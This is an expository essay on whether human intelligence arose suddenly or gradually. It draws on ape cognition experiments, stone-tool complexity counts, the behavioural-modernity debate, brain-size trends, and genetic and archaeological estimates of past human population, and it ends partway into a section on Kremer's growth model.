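The social learning scores, 86% for children and 10% for chimpanzees, are compatible with almost any size of gap in underlying ability. Suppose, for illustration, that solving the problem took ten equally hard steps and that one mistake ruined the attempt. A child who got each step right 98.5% of the time would succeed in 86% of attempts, because 0.985 to the tenth power is about 0.86. By the same calculation, a chimpanzee that got each step right 79.4% of the time would succeed in 10% of attempts.

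| Scale | Children | Chimpanzees | Children's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success at each of ten steps | 98.5% | 79.4% | 1.24 times |
| Success at the whole task | 86% | 10% | 8.6 times |
| Successes for each failure | 6.1 | 0.11 | 55 times |

On the same evidence, the children are 24% better or 55 times better depending on the scale, and none of the scales is the true one. The choice of scale also affects how sudden the change would have looked. If reliability at each step had risen steadily over human evolution, success at tasks with many steps would have stayed low for a long time and then climbed steeply.

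Psychologists often convert scores to standard deviations instead of using raw percentages. *Corpus callosum microstructure in chimpanzees (pan troglodytes)*, a 2025 brain-imaging study, does this with the scores of 99 chimpanzees on 13 of the tasks. This works well for comparing one chimpanzee with another. But the size of a standard deviation depends on how much the tested animals differ from each other, so the same gap between species looks twice as large if those animals vary half as much.

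### Memory for numerals

On one task, a chimpanzee seemed to beat people. *Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees* (Inoue and Matsuzawa, 2007) describes six chimpanzees, three mothers and their offspring, that had learned to touch the numerals 1 to 9 in order on a screen. In the hardest test, five numerals appeared for a fraction of a second before white squares covered them, and the chimpanzee had to touch the squares in the order of the numerals they hid. A random guess would succeed once in 120 attempts.

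The researchers gave this test to Ayumu, who was the best of the young chimpanzees, and to his mother Ai and nine university students. As the display time fell from 650 to 210 milliseconds, Ai and the students got worse, but Ayumu did not. At 210 milliseconds, which is too short for the eyes to explore the screen, he answered correctly about 79% of the time, far more often than any student. Inoue and Matsuzawa compared his memory to eidetic imagery, the ability of some children to retain a detailed picture of a scene.

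But Ayumu had practised related tasks for years and then had ten sessions on this one, whereas each student had a single session. Silberberg and Kearns (2009), in *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans*, gave two people practice, and they matched him. Cook and Wilson (2010), in *Do young chimpanzees have extraordinary working memory?*, trained two students, who did substantially better than he had. Four people are a small sample, but so is one chimpanzee, and Ai had scored below the average untrained student. Practice also matters in tests that apes fail. For example, a toddler has had far more practice than most apes at working out what a person is pointing at.

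Estimates of chimpanzees' working memory, the information a mind can hold and use at one moment, still vary widely. Read, Manrique and Walker (2022) reviewed the experiments in *On the working memory of humans and great apes* and put it at one to three items, against five to nine in humans. That would make the typical human capacity three and a half times the chimpanzee one. However, some psychologists think people can attend to only about four items at once and reach seven by using memory strategies. If the human figure is four, it is only twice the chimpanzee one. Ayumu's five numerals are also hard to reconcile with a limit of three, unless he remembered the whole screen as one picture. A researcher who ran separate tests takes the opposite view from Read and colleagues in an article in The Conversation, *Chimpanzees’ working memory is remarkably similar to our own*.

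### Building on earlier solutions

People's technology goes far beyond what one person could invent, because each generation adds to what it learned from the last. In 2012, Dean, Kendal and colleagues looked for the abilities behind this in *Identification of the Social and Cognitive Processes Underlying Human Cumulative Culture*. They gave versions of the same puzzle box to groups of children, chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys. Sliding a door released a modest reward. Pressing a button allowed the door to slide further, which released a better one, and turning a dial gave access to the best. The animals got carrot, apple and then grapes, and the children got increasingly attractive stickers.

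The chimpanzees had 30 hours with the box. Only one of 33 reached the third stage, and four more reached the second. The researchers then trained one female in each of four other groups to perform all three stages, but the females' companions did little better. The capuchins had 53 hours, and none reached the third stage. The three- and four-year-old children had two and a half hours, and 15 of 35 reached the third stage, about 14 times the chimpanzees' success rate.

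Dean and colleagues attribute the difference to social behaviour. Children taught one another on 23 occasions, always with words, and copied one another's actions. They gave away 215 of the stickers they had won, while no chimpanzee or capuchin voluntarily gave away any food. Children who received more help reached higher stages, and none of the 11 who received no help reached the third stage. The team found little evidence for other explanations, such as theft of rewards, dominant animals keeping others from the box, or animals settling for the easiest reward.

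But the original study had no children working alone, so Reindl, Gwilliams and colleagues (2020) tested 35 in *Skills and motivations underlying children's cumulative cultural learning*. Nine reached the third stage within 20 minutes, not significantly fewer than the 15 in the original groups. Being in a group seems mainly to have helped children get started, since 27 of the children in groups solved at least the first stage, compared with 16 of those working alone. Teaching, copying and sharing were therefore useful, but children could reach the third stage without them.

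In the control, children working alone for 20 minutes succeeded far more often than chimpanzees that had spent 30 hours with the box in groups, so help from others during the experiment can't explain most of the difference between the species. That gap might reflect better individual problem-solving, but the children had also heard an explanation of the rewards and had probably handled many toys with buttons and dials.

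### Learning what nobody in the group could invent

Reindl and colleagues distinguish two meanings of cumulative culture. Some researchers use the term for any process in which a technique improves as individuals copy and modify it. Japanese macaques may meet this definition, because their way of washing food became more efficient over 60 years. Others also require that the final technique be too difficult for any individual to invent alone. The solution to Dean's puzzle box doesn't meet that requirement, since children can find it alone.

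Two experiments in 2024 came closer to meeting the stricter requirement. Van Leeuwen and colleagues, in *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, gave two groups, 66 chimpanzees in all, a puzzle box and everything needed to open it. None succeeded in three months. The researchers then trained one chimpanzee in each group, and 14 others learned the skill. Bridges and colleagues, in *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, used a box that bees had to open in two steps, with food only after the second. Untrained bees failed even with up to 24 days of access. The researchers could train demonstrators only by temporarily rewarding the first step, but about a third of the bees that watched a demonstrator learned both steps without that reward.

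So humans aren't the only animals that can learn from others what they have failed to work out alone, and if bumblebees can do it, this ability can't by itself account for human technology. But humans devised both skills and trained the first animals to use them. Neither experiment showed animals improving on what they had learned, and failure over a few weeks or months doesn't prove that no individual could ever have succeeded. Some primatologists think wild chimpanzees developed their more elaborate techniques, such as extracting honey from underground nests, through successive improvements. *Collective knowledge and the dynamics of culture in chimpanzees* points out, however, that they infer this history from differences between sites, because nobody observed the steps.

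The remaining gap between humans and other apes is mostly in how readily they copy others and how many improvements they can build on one another. *Cognitive flexibility supports the development of cumulative cultural learning in children* (Davis, Rawlings and colleagues, 2022) reports that most of the children who had learned an inefficient way to open a box switched after seeing a better one. Chimpanzees in earlier experiments had tended not to switch. Other work has narrowed the gap in understanding minds. *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition* describes chimpanzees that look towards the place where a person wrongly believes an object to be, which suggests at least an implicit grasp of false belief.

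### A difference in kind or in capacity

Researchers still disagree about whether these findings show a difference of degree or of kind. Laland and Seed (2021), in *Understanding Human Cognitive Uniqueness*, call the subject poorly understood. Charles Darwin held that human and animal minds differ only in degree. Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008), in *Darwin's mistake*, think he was wrong, and that continuous biological evolution produced a profound discontinuity between human and animal minds. They attribute it to reasoning about relations between relations. Many animals can learn that two shapes are the same. Seeing that a pair of circles is like a pair of squares, and unlike a circle with a triangle, is harder because it requires comparing relations rather than shapes. Penn and colleagues argue that humans come far closer than other animals to having a system that represents such relations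 with symbols and combines them systematically.

In *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity* (2024), Cantlon and Piantadosi argued instead that evolution gradually increased how much information the brain can process and share between memory, attention and learning. They think experiments that seem to reveal a special human faculty, such as social reasoning, are misleading because the tasks also demand more information processing. Carnegie Mellon University's *Rethinking What Makes Human Intelligence Unique* describes the theories they reject as "silver bullet" theories, which attribute human intelligence to a single cognitive change.

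Herrmann's results are hard to explain on a simple version of the capacity view. Read and colleagues estimate that chimpanzees have about as much working memory as children aged four or five. If that is right, the two-and-a-half-year-olds probably had no more working memory than the chimpanzees, yet they did much better on social tasks. Cantlon and Piantadosi could reply that capacity means more than the number of items in working memory, but they would then need to measure it without relying on the tasks they want to explain.

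An experiment that varied memory load and relational complexity separately would help to decide between the two views. If capacity explains the difference, apes should succeed at relations between relations when the load is low enough, and people should fail as apes do when something else occupies their memory. If Penn and colleagues are right, apes should continue to fail at low loads, even though they can solve simpler problems with just as many items. The loads are hard to match, however, because a relation between relations may itself take up more memory. Wasserman (2008), in *On possible discontinuities between human and nonhuman minds*, also points out that nobody knows which early experiences prepare children for this kind of reasoning, and that animals given those experiences might get further. Apes' failure would therefore be weak evidence against the capacity view unless they had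 had similar preparation.

Resolving this dispute would not establish whether the change was sudden. Penn and colleagues use "discontinuity" to mean a deep gap between living species, which extinct hominins could have crossed in many small steps. Conversely, a gradual increase in capacity could make new abilities appear abruptly. For example, recognising that the sequence ABAB repeats requires remembering at least four items, so increasing an animal's memory from three items to four could enable it to see the pattern.

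Any date for the change has to come from what hominins left behind. *Humans 40,000 y ago developed a system of conventional signs*, published in 2026, estimates that sequences of marks made by early modern humans in Central Europe required about as much information capacity as the earliest forerunner of cuneiform writing. On that estimate, the capacity had appeared by about 40,000 years ago, but it could be much older. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that the crucial social skills had not yet appeared in *Homo erectus* one to two million years ago, because its brain grew in childhood much as a chimpanzee's does and there are few signs that its groups differed much in culture.

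## What stone tools and ornaments show about behaviour

Archaeologists infer ability from an artefact by working out how it was made, often by trying to copy it, and then what its maker must have been able to remember, plan or learn. For example, the maker of a stone-tipped spear has to prepare the stone, the shaft and often an adhesive before joining them. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* argues that this is extremely difficult to learn just by watching, so the makers must have had a better way of learning.

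An artefact shows the minimum ability its maker had and the latest date by which that ability had appeared. The maker may have been capable of much more, and other people may have had the same ability long before. It is hard to say how much more or how long before, because most materials rot, archaeologists have dug in some places more than others, and people don't do everything they can.

The oldest known wooden spears come from waterlogged ground in northern Europe. In *The Evolution of Stone Tool Traditions*, Paige (2022) doubts that similar sites from that period survive in warmer places. There is at least one exception, at Kalambo Falls in Zambia, where wet ground preserved two logs that someone shaped to fit together at least 476,000 years ago. Rope, nets and clothing rarely last that long, and speech leaves no trace.

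Archaeologists have searched some regions far more thoroughly than others, and erosion has destroyed many old sites. The oldest known example of any type of tool or ornament is therefore probably younger than the first one made. *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* uses the ages of known sites to estimate that hominins began flaking stone about 3.9 million years ago, some 600,000 years before the oldest tools found so far.

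Unused abilities leave no evidence. Nobody wrote anything until about 5,500 years ago, but children from any human population can learn to write. An archaeologist who treated writing as a test of mental ability would wrongly conclude that human minds changed then.

### Counting the steps in a stone tool

Stone lasts better than other materials, so it provides the longest record of behaviour. In *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, Paige and Perreault (2024) used this record to find out when hominins came to depend on cumulative culture. They broke down 62 ways of making stone tools, from 57 sites, into procedural units, which are distinct steps such as turning the stone between blows or preparing the surface that the hammer will hit. In a dissertation containing an earlier version of the analysis, Paige lists 33 possible steps and counts how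 many appear in published descriptions of a site's tools.

Long sequences of toolmaking steps are hard to invent alone, so a long enough one suggests that its makers built on what earlier generations had learned. To estimate how many steps are possible without cumulative culture, Paige and Perreault looked at the tools of chimpanzees and other primates, the work of people who had never shaped stone, and experiments in which researchers struck flakes at random.

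According to Arizona State University's *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024), these baselines range from one to six steps. The highest in the dissertation is six, for the brush-tipped probe that chimpanzees in the Republic of Congo make and maintain to catch termites. The steps include splitting the stick and fraying its end with their teeth. Random flaking reached five steps: using a hard hammer, holding the stone in the hand, turning it, striking flakes from around its edge, and removing a large flake from the prepared face. Some of the stones looked like handaxes, although the experimenters were not trying to make any particular shape.

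| Years ago | Steps in making a tool | Compared with the baseline of 1–6 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3–1.8 million | 2–4 | within it |
| 1.8 million–600,000 | 4–7 | overlaps and slightly exceeds it |
| Since 600,000 | 5–18 | up to three times its maximum |

Scientific American gives an example from near each end of the series. A 2.6-million-year-old sharpened flake from Ethiopia took three steps to make, and a blade from Finland, about 10,000 years old, took 19, which is one more than the university's maximum.

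Paige and Perreault conclude that tools became significantly more complex than the baseline only after about 600,000 years ago. That is about 300,000 years before the earliest known *Homo sapiens*, and possibly before the Neanderthal and modern human lineages separated. Evidence of controlled fire, hearths and tools with handles also becomes more common in roughly this period.

The date depends on what counts as exceeding the baseline. Paige's dissertation, which used 56 sequences, puts the crossing at about 1.8 million years ago, because toolmakers at Nyabusosi in Uganda were then using seven steps. Unlike random flaking, their method included preparing the striking surface and trimming the sides of the stone to keep its face curved. That date rests on a single site slightly above the baseline, and requiring a statistically clear excess moves it to 600,000 years ago. *Dataset describing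 presence or absence of stone tool making techniques* (2023) has more entries than the dissertation's version, but the dates differ mainly because of the test.

The number of steps is also only a rough guide to difficulty. The termite probe scores twice as high as the Ethiopian flake, but Tattersall thinks making stone tools is beyond today's great apes. Paige cites an experiment in which modern people struggled to make even simple flakes efficiently without someone to learn from. Tools below the baseline may therefore also have depended on learning from others.

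The counts also contain some errors. One layer at a site can mix the work of many generations, which makes a sequence look longer than any one person's. Archaeologists describe similar stones in different ways, and *Late Acheulian stone-working by the riverbank* suggests that this explains some of the differences between sites in Israel.

### Whether tools suddenly became more complex

Only 12 of the sequences in Paige's dissertation are more than about 770,000 years old, while 44 are more recent. A larger sample is more likely to include an extreme case, so this imbalance alone could make the longest known sequence grow over time. It would not similarly raise the median, which rose from five steps in the older group to ten between 770,000 and 12,000 years ago. The increase is therefore probably real, even if its timing is unclear.

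Paige then looked for a point when the longest sequence began to grow faster. His model assumed there was exactly one such point and placed it between 740,000 and 40,000 years ago. When he allowed for errors in the dates and counts, and for the larger number of recent sites, the range widened to cover the whole 3.3 million years. We therefore can't use the series to date a break in growth rate, let alone to establish a jump.

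Other measures of complexity give different results. *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* counts levels of nested action. For example, a toolmaker might prepare a surface in order to strike it, and strike it in order to get a flake. The paper finds four levels in the earliest stone-flaking and six in the later handaxe period, a much smaller increase than in the number of steps. Paige cites another study of nesting in which the most complex technique was Levallois, which is older than *Homo sapiens* and involves shaping a stone so that the next flake comes off in a planned form.

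Neanderthal toolmaking was about as complex as that of modern humans. The median Neanderthal sequence had 10.5 steps, against 10 for *Homo sapiens* before the end of the ice age, although these figures come from only six and eleven sequences respectively. None of this suggests a leap in toolmaking when *Homo sapiens* appeared. The median rose only to 11.5 after farming began, but stone tools are a poor measure of later changes because people increasingly applied their ingenuity to other materials.

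### The dispute over behavioural modernity

A change in how people thought may not show up in their tools. Archaeologists use the term behavioural modernity for a set of behaviours, including making ornaments, art and complex tools, that they take as signs of minds like ours. They disagree about whether these behaviours appeared suddenly.

Richard Klein, an archaeologist at Stanford University, argues that modern human behaviour appeared about 50,000 years ago, when a genetic mutation changed how the brain was organised, perhaps by making fully modern language possible. He points to ostrich-eggshell beads about 40,000 years old at Enkapune Ya Muto in Kenya, and to the abundant art and ornaments that followed in Europe. He also cites animal bones from the South African coast, which show that earlier people caught few fish or flying birds and hunted placid eland more than dangerous buffalo.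 Later people took more of the difficult prey. In his view, these new abilities led to the rapid spread of *Homo sapiens* across Eurasia.

In 2000, Sally McBrearty and Alison Brooks argued that this revolution never happened. Its supposed components, they wrote, appeared one at a time in widely separated parts of Africa, and people later took them to other continents. Their examples include blades and pigment from the Kapthurin Formation in Kenya, about 280,000 years old, and barbed bone points from Katanda in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which they dated to about 90,000 years ago. On this view, Europe seems to have had a revolution because its record switches from one population to another.

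Eleanor Scerri and Manuel Will reviewed the African evidence again in 2023. They also found no point at which a full set of modern behaviours appeared together, but they rejected the idea that these behaviours accumulated steadily across the continent. Innovations began at different times in different regions and often disappeared. They think people had similar minds and that the differences came from their circumstances, including population size and how well groups were connected.

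Weber (2023), in *Quantum Leaps in Human Biocultural Evolution and the Relationship to Cranial Capacity*, gives dates for several of the finds that matter to this dispute:

| Find | Years ago |
|---|---|
| Ring-shaped structures in Bruniquel Cave, France, probably by early Neanderthals | 176,000 |
| First hints of ornaments | 130,000 and 115,000 |
| Ochre drawing at Blombos Cave, South Africa | 73,000 |
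| Hand stencil and red wall paintings in Spain, possibly by Neanderthals | 64,000 |
| Engraved deer bone at Einhornhöhle, Germany, attributed to Neanderthals | 51,000 |
| Musical instruments and figurines at Geißenklösterle, Germany | 42,000 |
| Cave paintings at Lubang Jeriji Saléh, Borneo | over 40,000 |

The Blombos drawing is more than 20,000 years older than Klein's date of 50,000 years ago, which contradicts the claim that nobody made symbols before then. Klein has replied that such finds are rare and often open to other interpretations. For instance, Weber notes that the engravings on eggshells from Diepkloof in South Africa, which are about as old as the drawing, may have been decoration without any meaning. But even decoration without meaning took effort that served no obvious practical purpose, and a mutation 50,000 years ago can't explain decoration made before it.

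A weaker version of Klein's claim is harder to refute. Art and ornament became far more common after about 50,000 years ago, and better preservation of younger sites may not explain all of the increase. But if one change in the brain were responsible, many kinds of behaviour should have improved together. Kadowaki, Wakano and colleagues report in *Delayed increase in stone tool cutting-edge productivity at the Middle-Upper Paleolithic transition* (2024) that toolmakers in southern Jordan began to get more cutting edge from their stone only after the transition to the new styles of tool. That is one region and one measure, but the delay fits a series of separate innovations better than a single change.

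The disappearances that Scerri and Will describe are a bigger problem for Klein, because a mutation that had spread through a population would not come and go as bead-making did. Some innovations may only seem to disappear because of gaps in excavation, but innovations also end at well-studied sites in southern Africa. By contrast, *A continuous record of early human stone tool production* (Key, Williams and colleagues, 2025) reports no gap in Africa's earliest stone tools long enough to suggest that hominins had lost the technique. This may be because simple flaking is easier to pass on or reinvent than bead-making.

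### Two views of how brains relate to artefacts

Tattersall and Weber both see a major change in the last 150,000 years or so, but they relate it to brain size in opposite ways.

Tattersall believes that symbolic thought was a departure from the long trend towards larger brains rather than its culmination. By symbolic thought he means dividing the world into mental symbols and recombining them to imagine how things might be. He thinks earlier hominins relied on intuition, which improved as brains grew. The anatomical changes that produced *Homo sapiens* by about 230,000 years ago also happened to produce a brain capable of symbolic thought, but nobody used it that way until around 100,000 years ago or somewhat earlier. He compares this to birds, which had feathers long before they flew. The trigger was probably the invention of language, which could have spread quickly among people whose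 brains were ready for it.

The dates are compatible with this order of events. Ornaments from 130,000 and 115,000 years ago are a little early, but Tattersall allows for that. Weber also cites average brain volumes for *Homo sapiens* of 1,536 ml between 200,000 and 76,000 years ago and 1,474 ml between 75,000 and 27,000 years ago, a fall of about 4%. This agrees with Tattersall's idea that symbolic thinkers needed less brain tissue, but Weber thinks the fall might instead come from self-domestication, in which selection against aggression produced bodily changes like those in domestic animals.

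The Neanderthal finds are harder for Tattersall to explain. If Neanderthals made symbols, either the ability evolved twice or it goes back to an ancestor that lived long before the anatomy he credits. The engraved bone from Einhornhöhle doesn't show that Neanderthals made symbols independently, because they could have learned from modern humans, who may have reached Europe by 54,000 years ago. The Spanish paintings are too old for that explanation, but archaeologists dispute who made them. The Bruniquel structures are older still, though building a ring in a cave does not necessarily require symbols.

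Tattersall's belief that the earliest *Homo sapiens* thought without symbols also rests on a lack of evidence. The 130,000 years between his date for the species and his date for symbols is a long time to have no symbolic objects, but people who sang, told stories and painted their skin would have left almost the same record as people who had no symbols.

Weber argues that brains and culture advanced together in steps. He plotted the brain volumes of 193 fossils and fitted three straight lines, with a computer choosing where each line should give way to the next:

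| Period | Increase in brain volume per million years |
|---|---|
| Before 2.1 million years ago | 25 ml |
| 2.1 million–113,000 years ago | 431 ml |
| After 113,000 years ago | 1,765 ml |

He links the earlier break to handaxes and fire, and the later one to ornaments and art. He calls these changes quantum leaps, but his fitted lines meet at both breaks, so in his analysis the growth rate changes but brain size does not jump.

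The later break probably comes from a change in which species the sample contains. Weber's own figures for *Homo sapiens* show brains shrinking slightly after about 75,000 years ago, when his line is steepest. The line can still rise because most of the recent fossils are large-brained Neanderthals and modern humans, whereas the earlier ones include many smaller-brained species. The break's date is also uncertain, with a standard error of 64,000 years. Two standard errors either way cover the period from the present to about 240,000 years ago, which includes both Klein's date and the origin of *Homo sapiens* in Tattersall's account.

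The match with artefacts is loose as well. Handaxes appeared 300,000 to 400,000 years after the earlier break, and the first stone tools more than a million years before it. Weber acknowledges that he has no numerical scale for culture, so he judges the match by eye, and almost any two things that increased over this period would seem to agree. Tool complexity offers a better test because Paige and Perreault measured it independently. Their threshold of 600,000 years ago falls in the middle of Weber's second period, where his line is straight, but it is close to the appearance of *Homo heidelbergensis*, whose larger brain Tattersall associates with throwing spears, shelters and tools with handles. This is some evidence that brains and tools advanced together at that point, although Weber's model does not show it.

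Weber warns that "leap" is a subjective term. He notes that the last century's advances in computing and genetics came in many small steps, but would look like one sudden leap to an archaeologist 40,000 years from now. We could likewise mistake gradual change for a leap when we study ancient beads and drawings.

### Why modern behaviour came so late

The delay between modern anatomy and modern behaviour ranges from zero to about a quarter of a million years, depending on which traits are compared. The Jebel Irhoud people had brains of modern size about 300,000 years ago, 170,000 years before the first hints of ornament and about 260,000 years before the instruments and figurines at Geißenklösterle. But their braincases were long and low. According to Weber, the round braincase of living people is recognisable only from about 100,000 years ago, so by that measure the first hints of ornament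 came slightly before modern anatomy.

Several explanations for the delay remain possible. The brain's internal organisation may have kept changing after it reached full size, and the change in shape hints that it did. Language may have been a late invention, as Tattersall thinks. Or people may have had the ability all along but lacked the numbers, contacts or circumstances to develop and keep new practices. The same new tool could result from mental change, migration, population or environment, and *Back(s) to basics* notes that archaeologists read changes in stoneworking as signs of all four.

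The archaeological record rules out the simplest explanation, that behaviour became modern as soon as brains were big enough. Neanderthals are further evidence against it, since their brains were about as large as ours but they left much less art. The record also counts strongly against the idea that a mutation about 50,000 years ago produced all symbolic behaviour. Genetic evidence weighs against this idea too. The earliest splits among living human populations probably happened more than 100,000 years ago, and all of those populations have language and art, so a later mutation would have had to reach every one of them through interbreeding.

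An earlier mutation is much harder to exclude, because it could have spread before those splits without visibly changing the skull. Distinguishing a new ability from a new use of an old one would require evidence of what people could learn, but artefacts show only what they made. Even a well-dated burst of beads and paintings would therefore be weak evidence that human intelligence had suddenly increased.

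## What genomes, sites and censuses show about human numbers

Art and ornament may have come late because people were too few or too scattered to keep new practices going. But nobody counted people until a few thousand years ago, so researchers estimate earlier numbers from genetic differences between living people and from the dates of archaeological sites.

### Genetic diversity

Any two copies of the same stretch of human DNA descend from one ancestral copy. That ancestor tends to be more recent in a small population, where each generation has fewer copies from which both could descend. If *N* individuals breed at random, each generation has 2*N* copies. The chance that two copies come from the same copy in the previous generation is therefore 1 in 2*N*, and their common ancestor lived 2*N* generations ago on average. Mutations accumulate along both lines of descent. If μ is the chance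 of a mutation per site per generation, the two copies should differ at a fraction of about 4*N*μ of their sites.

Two copies of the human genome differ at roughly one site in 1,000. *Khoisan hunter-gatherers have been the largest population* uses a mutation rate of 2.5 per 100 million sites per generation, which gives an effective population size (*N*) of about 10,000. Later studies that counted new mutations in children found about half that rate, which doubles the estimate to about 20,000.

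This *N* is the effective population size, the size of an idealised population with the same genetic diversity. The census population, the number of individuals alive, is usually far larger, partly because periods of low population have a disproportionate effect on diversity. For example, a population that numbers 100,000 for nine generations and 1,000 for one has an average size of about 90,000 but an effective size of about 9,200. In wild animals the effective size is often around a tenth of the census, but the ratio varies too much to convert one reliably into the other. The eight billion people alive today still have the genetic diversity of a small population because nearly all human population growth is too recent to have changed it.

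Census size and effective size can rank populations in opposite orders. The Khoisan peoples of southern Africa are a tiny minority today, but they have had the largest effective size of the groups in that study for about 120,000 years. Their effective size fell to 74% of its peak, compared with 31% for the Yoruba of West Africa and 8–9% for Europeans and Asians.

Each stretch of DNA has its own meeting date, so geneticists can also infer how effective size changed over time. The method reaches back about two million years but is unreliable for the last 20,000 or so. It also usually assumes one freely mixing population. If the ancestors lived in separate groups, copies from different groups could not meet more recently than the groups last mixed, and the result can look like a change in size. *The First Modern Human Dispersals across Africa* describes such divisions as plausible. It also describes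 anything more than a very shallow bottleneck when modern humans appeared as unlikely on the genetic evidence, so the species does not seem to have begun with a handful of founders.

### Dated sites and historical counts

Archaeologists can estimate population changes over roughly the last 50,000 years from radiocarbon dates, assuming that more people leave more charcoal, bones and rubbish. *Late Glacial and Early Holocene human demographic responses*, a study of Atlantic Iberia, started with 371 dates from 62 sites. The researchers removed dates with errors above 200 years and those without a clear link to human activity. To stop heavily excavated sites from dominating, they kept one date for each 30-year phase of a site, which left 284. They then added up the probabilities of these dates for each year, correcting for the loss of older open-air sites.

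The result is a curve of relative numbers in one region, not a head count, and it can be badly wrong. *Population growth as a driver of initial domestication in Eastern North America* finds four periods of growth and two of decline, the second decline lasting from 1,100 years ago to the present. On the radiocarbon calendar, "the present" is 1950, when the region had more people than ever. Some of that decline may reflect the deaths of Native Americans after Europeans arrived, but archaeologists also have less need to radiocarbon-date recent sites.

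Written counts begin with the censuses of ancient Rome and China. Most long-run totals come from the 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who added up regional estimates. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) quotes their defence of their early figures: "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Published series borrow from one another, so agreement between them is weak evidence that they are right. The economist Michael Kremer and the historian Angus Maddison, for example, both relied on McEvedy and Jones for much of the period before 1500, according to *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (What We Owe the Future, 2023). Even in the 1970s, estimates of China's population at the time differed by up to 15%.

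### How many people there were

These are reasonable ranges for the census population. The earliest ones are little more than orders of magnitude.

| Time | Number alive |
|---|---|
| *Homo*, around a million years ago | 0.1–0.5 million |
| *Homo sapiens* before farming | 0.1 million to a few million |
| Start of farming | 1–10 million (often put at 4 million) |
| 1800 | 0.9–1 billion |
| Now | 8.3 billion |
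| Chimpanzees now | 0.17–0.47 million |

*Homo sapiens* spent about 290,000 of its 300,000 years with at most a few million members. At the end of the ice age, about four million people were spread over every continent except Antarctica, with roughly 30 square kilometres of land each. Chimpanzees in good forest often live at densities above one per square kilometre. By then, the range of environments people could live in set them apart.

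Four million people is about 10 to 20 times the number of chimpanzees alive today. Humans now outnumber chimpanzees by between 18,000 and 49,000 to one, so most of this lead arose after farming began. The recent decline of chimpanzees contributed a little.

Readers can easily mistake an effective size for a head count. *WEEK 2*, DeLong's (2026) notes for a course in economic history, begins with 10,000 foragers 75,000 years ago. That figure is close to the genetic estimate of effective size, so the number of people alive was probably several times larger.

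### The disputed bottleneck 900,000 years ago

In 2023, Wangjie Hu and colleagues reported that human ancestors came close to extinction long before *Homo sapiens* appeared. They estimated that only about 1,280 breeding individuals were left between 930,000 and 813,000 years ago. The total population would have been larger, but still small enough to be in constant danger throughout those 117,000 years.

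Hu and colleagues used the genomes of 3,154 living people. They counted how many of the sampled copies carried each genetic variant, then tallied how many variants were carried by one copy, by two, and so on. Population history affects this tally. Rapid recent growth, for instance, produces many rare variants. Their program, FitCoal, calculates the tally expected under different histories and looks for the history whose tally best matches the observed one. The bottleneck appeared in all ten of their African populations but did not appear directly in the non-African ones, which should have had the same ancestors at that date. They attributed this difference to the later bottleneck among people who left Africa, which could have hidden the earlier one.

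Other geneticists soon disputed the result. Yun Deng, Rasmus Nielsen and Yun Song concluded that it was probably a statistical artefact. Trevor Cousins and Arun Durvasula found that histories without a severe bottleneck could match the tally about as well. They also pointed out that a crash of that size should show up in methods that use the arrangement of differences along each genome, but doesn't. The Khoisan study used one of those methods and found a slow decline in effective size between 2 million and 500,000 years ago, followed by a recovery. Very old signals are easy to misread. *Dating genomic variants and shared ancestry in population-scale sequencing data* reports an older bottleneck, 60,000 to 80,000 generations ago, but describes it as a likely artefact of inaccurate dating.

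A milder decline has more support. *Divergence, demography and gene loss along the human lineage* estimates that effective population size fell from 100,000 to 10,000 about 980,000 years ago. If the size had always been 10,000, almost every gene would trace back to a common ancestor within the last two million years, but 19% of those examined went back further. So the older population must have been larger or more divided.

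Hu and colleagues also cited a gap in the fossil record. *Pan‐Africanism vs. single‐origin of Homo sapiens* describes the record as poor from 900,000 to 600,000 years ago, which is a bad match for a bottleneck that supposedly ended 813,000 years ago, some 200,000 years before the record improves. The severe version of the bottleneck is probably wrong, and even if it is right, the recovery came half a million years too early to be a leap at the origin of our species.

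### What farming did to numbers and health

Farming feeds more people from the same land, and settled mothers can have children closer together. *The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe* (Downey, Bocaege and colleagues, 2014) compared radiocarbon dates with the share of young skeletons in prehistoric cemeteries. A growing population has many children, so that share is higher. Both kinds of evidence showed faster growth after farming reached Europe, and the two were significantly correlated. This gives some support to the radiocarbon method, since cemeteries and dated sites are open to different errors.

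The order of population change and farming varied by region. In Kyushu, in southern Japan, the population growth rate changed about 100 years after the first evidence of rice farming, according to *A Bayesian approach for fitting and comparing demographic growth models*. In eastern North America, the population had roughly doubled by about the time people domesticated their first crops, so crowding may have led to farming there.

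In 2016, Jabran Zahid, Erick Robinson and Robert Kelly used radiocarbon dates to estimate long-run population growth among foragers in Wyoming and Colorado between 13,000 and 6,000 years ago. They got 0.04% a year, a doubling about every 1,700 years. European societies that were taking up farming at the time grew at the same rate. Zahid and colleagues inferred that climate or human biology, rather than the way people got their food, limited growth over the long run.

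This need not contradict the evidence for a surge, because early farming populations often boomed and then declined, and a long-term average hides both. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* reports that numbers in the central Mediterranean rose sharply when farming arrived about 8,100 years ago but peaked only 600 years later. As with brain size, growth rates over short and long periods are not comparable. Foragers had setbacks too. *Palaeodemographic modelling supports a population bottleneck during the Pleistocene-Holocene transition in Iberia* (Fernández-López de Pablo and colleagues, 2019) found exponential growth as the climate warmed, and then a bottleneck around the end of the ice age.

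But Zahid's rate is hard to reconcile with the standard estimates of world population. Growth of 0.04% a year would have multiplied the population by 11 between 10,000 and 4000 BC, while McEvedy and Jones estimate that it rose only from 4 million to 7 million. Either the foragers of Wyoming and Colorado increased unusually fast or the world estimates are wrong by a large factor.

People did not become healthier as their numbers grew. DeLong says early farmers became "shorter, sicker, and more unequal" than their foraging ancestors. The central Mediterranean study found a more mixed pattern in body size and diet, so the harm varied between places. A species can therefore succeed as measured by population while its members' lives get worse.

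### Kremer's smooth curve

Whether this history contains sudden breaks depends partly on the curve one expects it to follow. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, derives a continuous curve that looks as if it has breaks.

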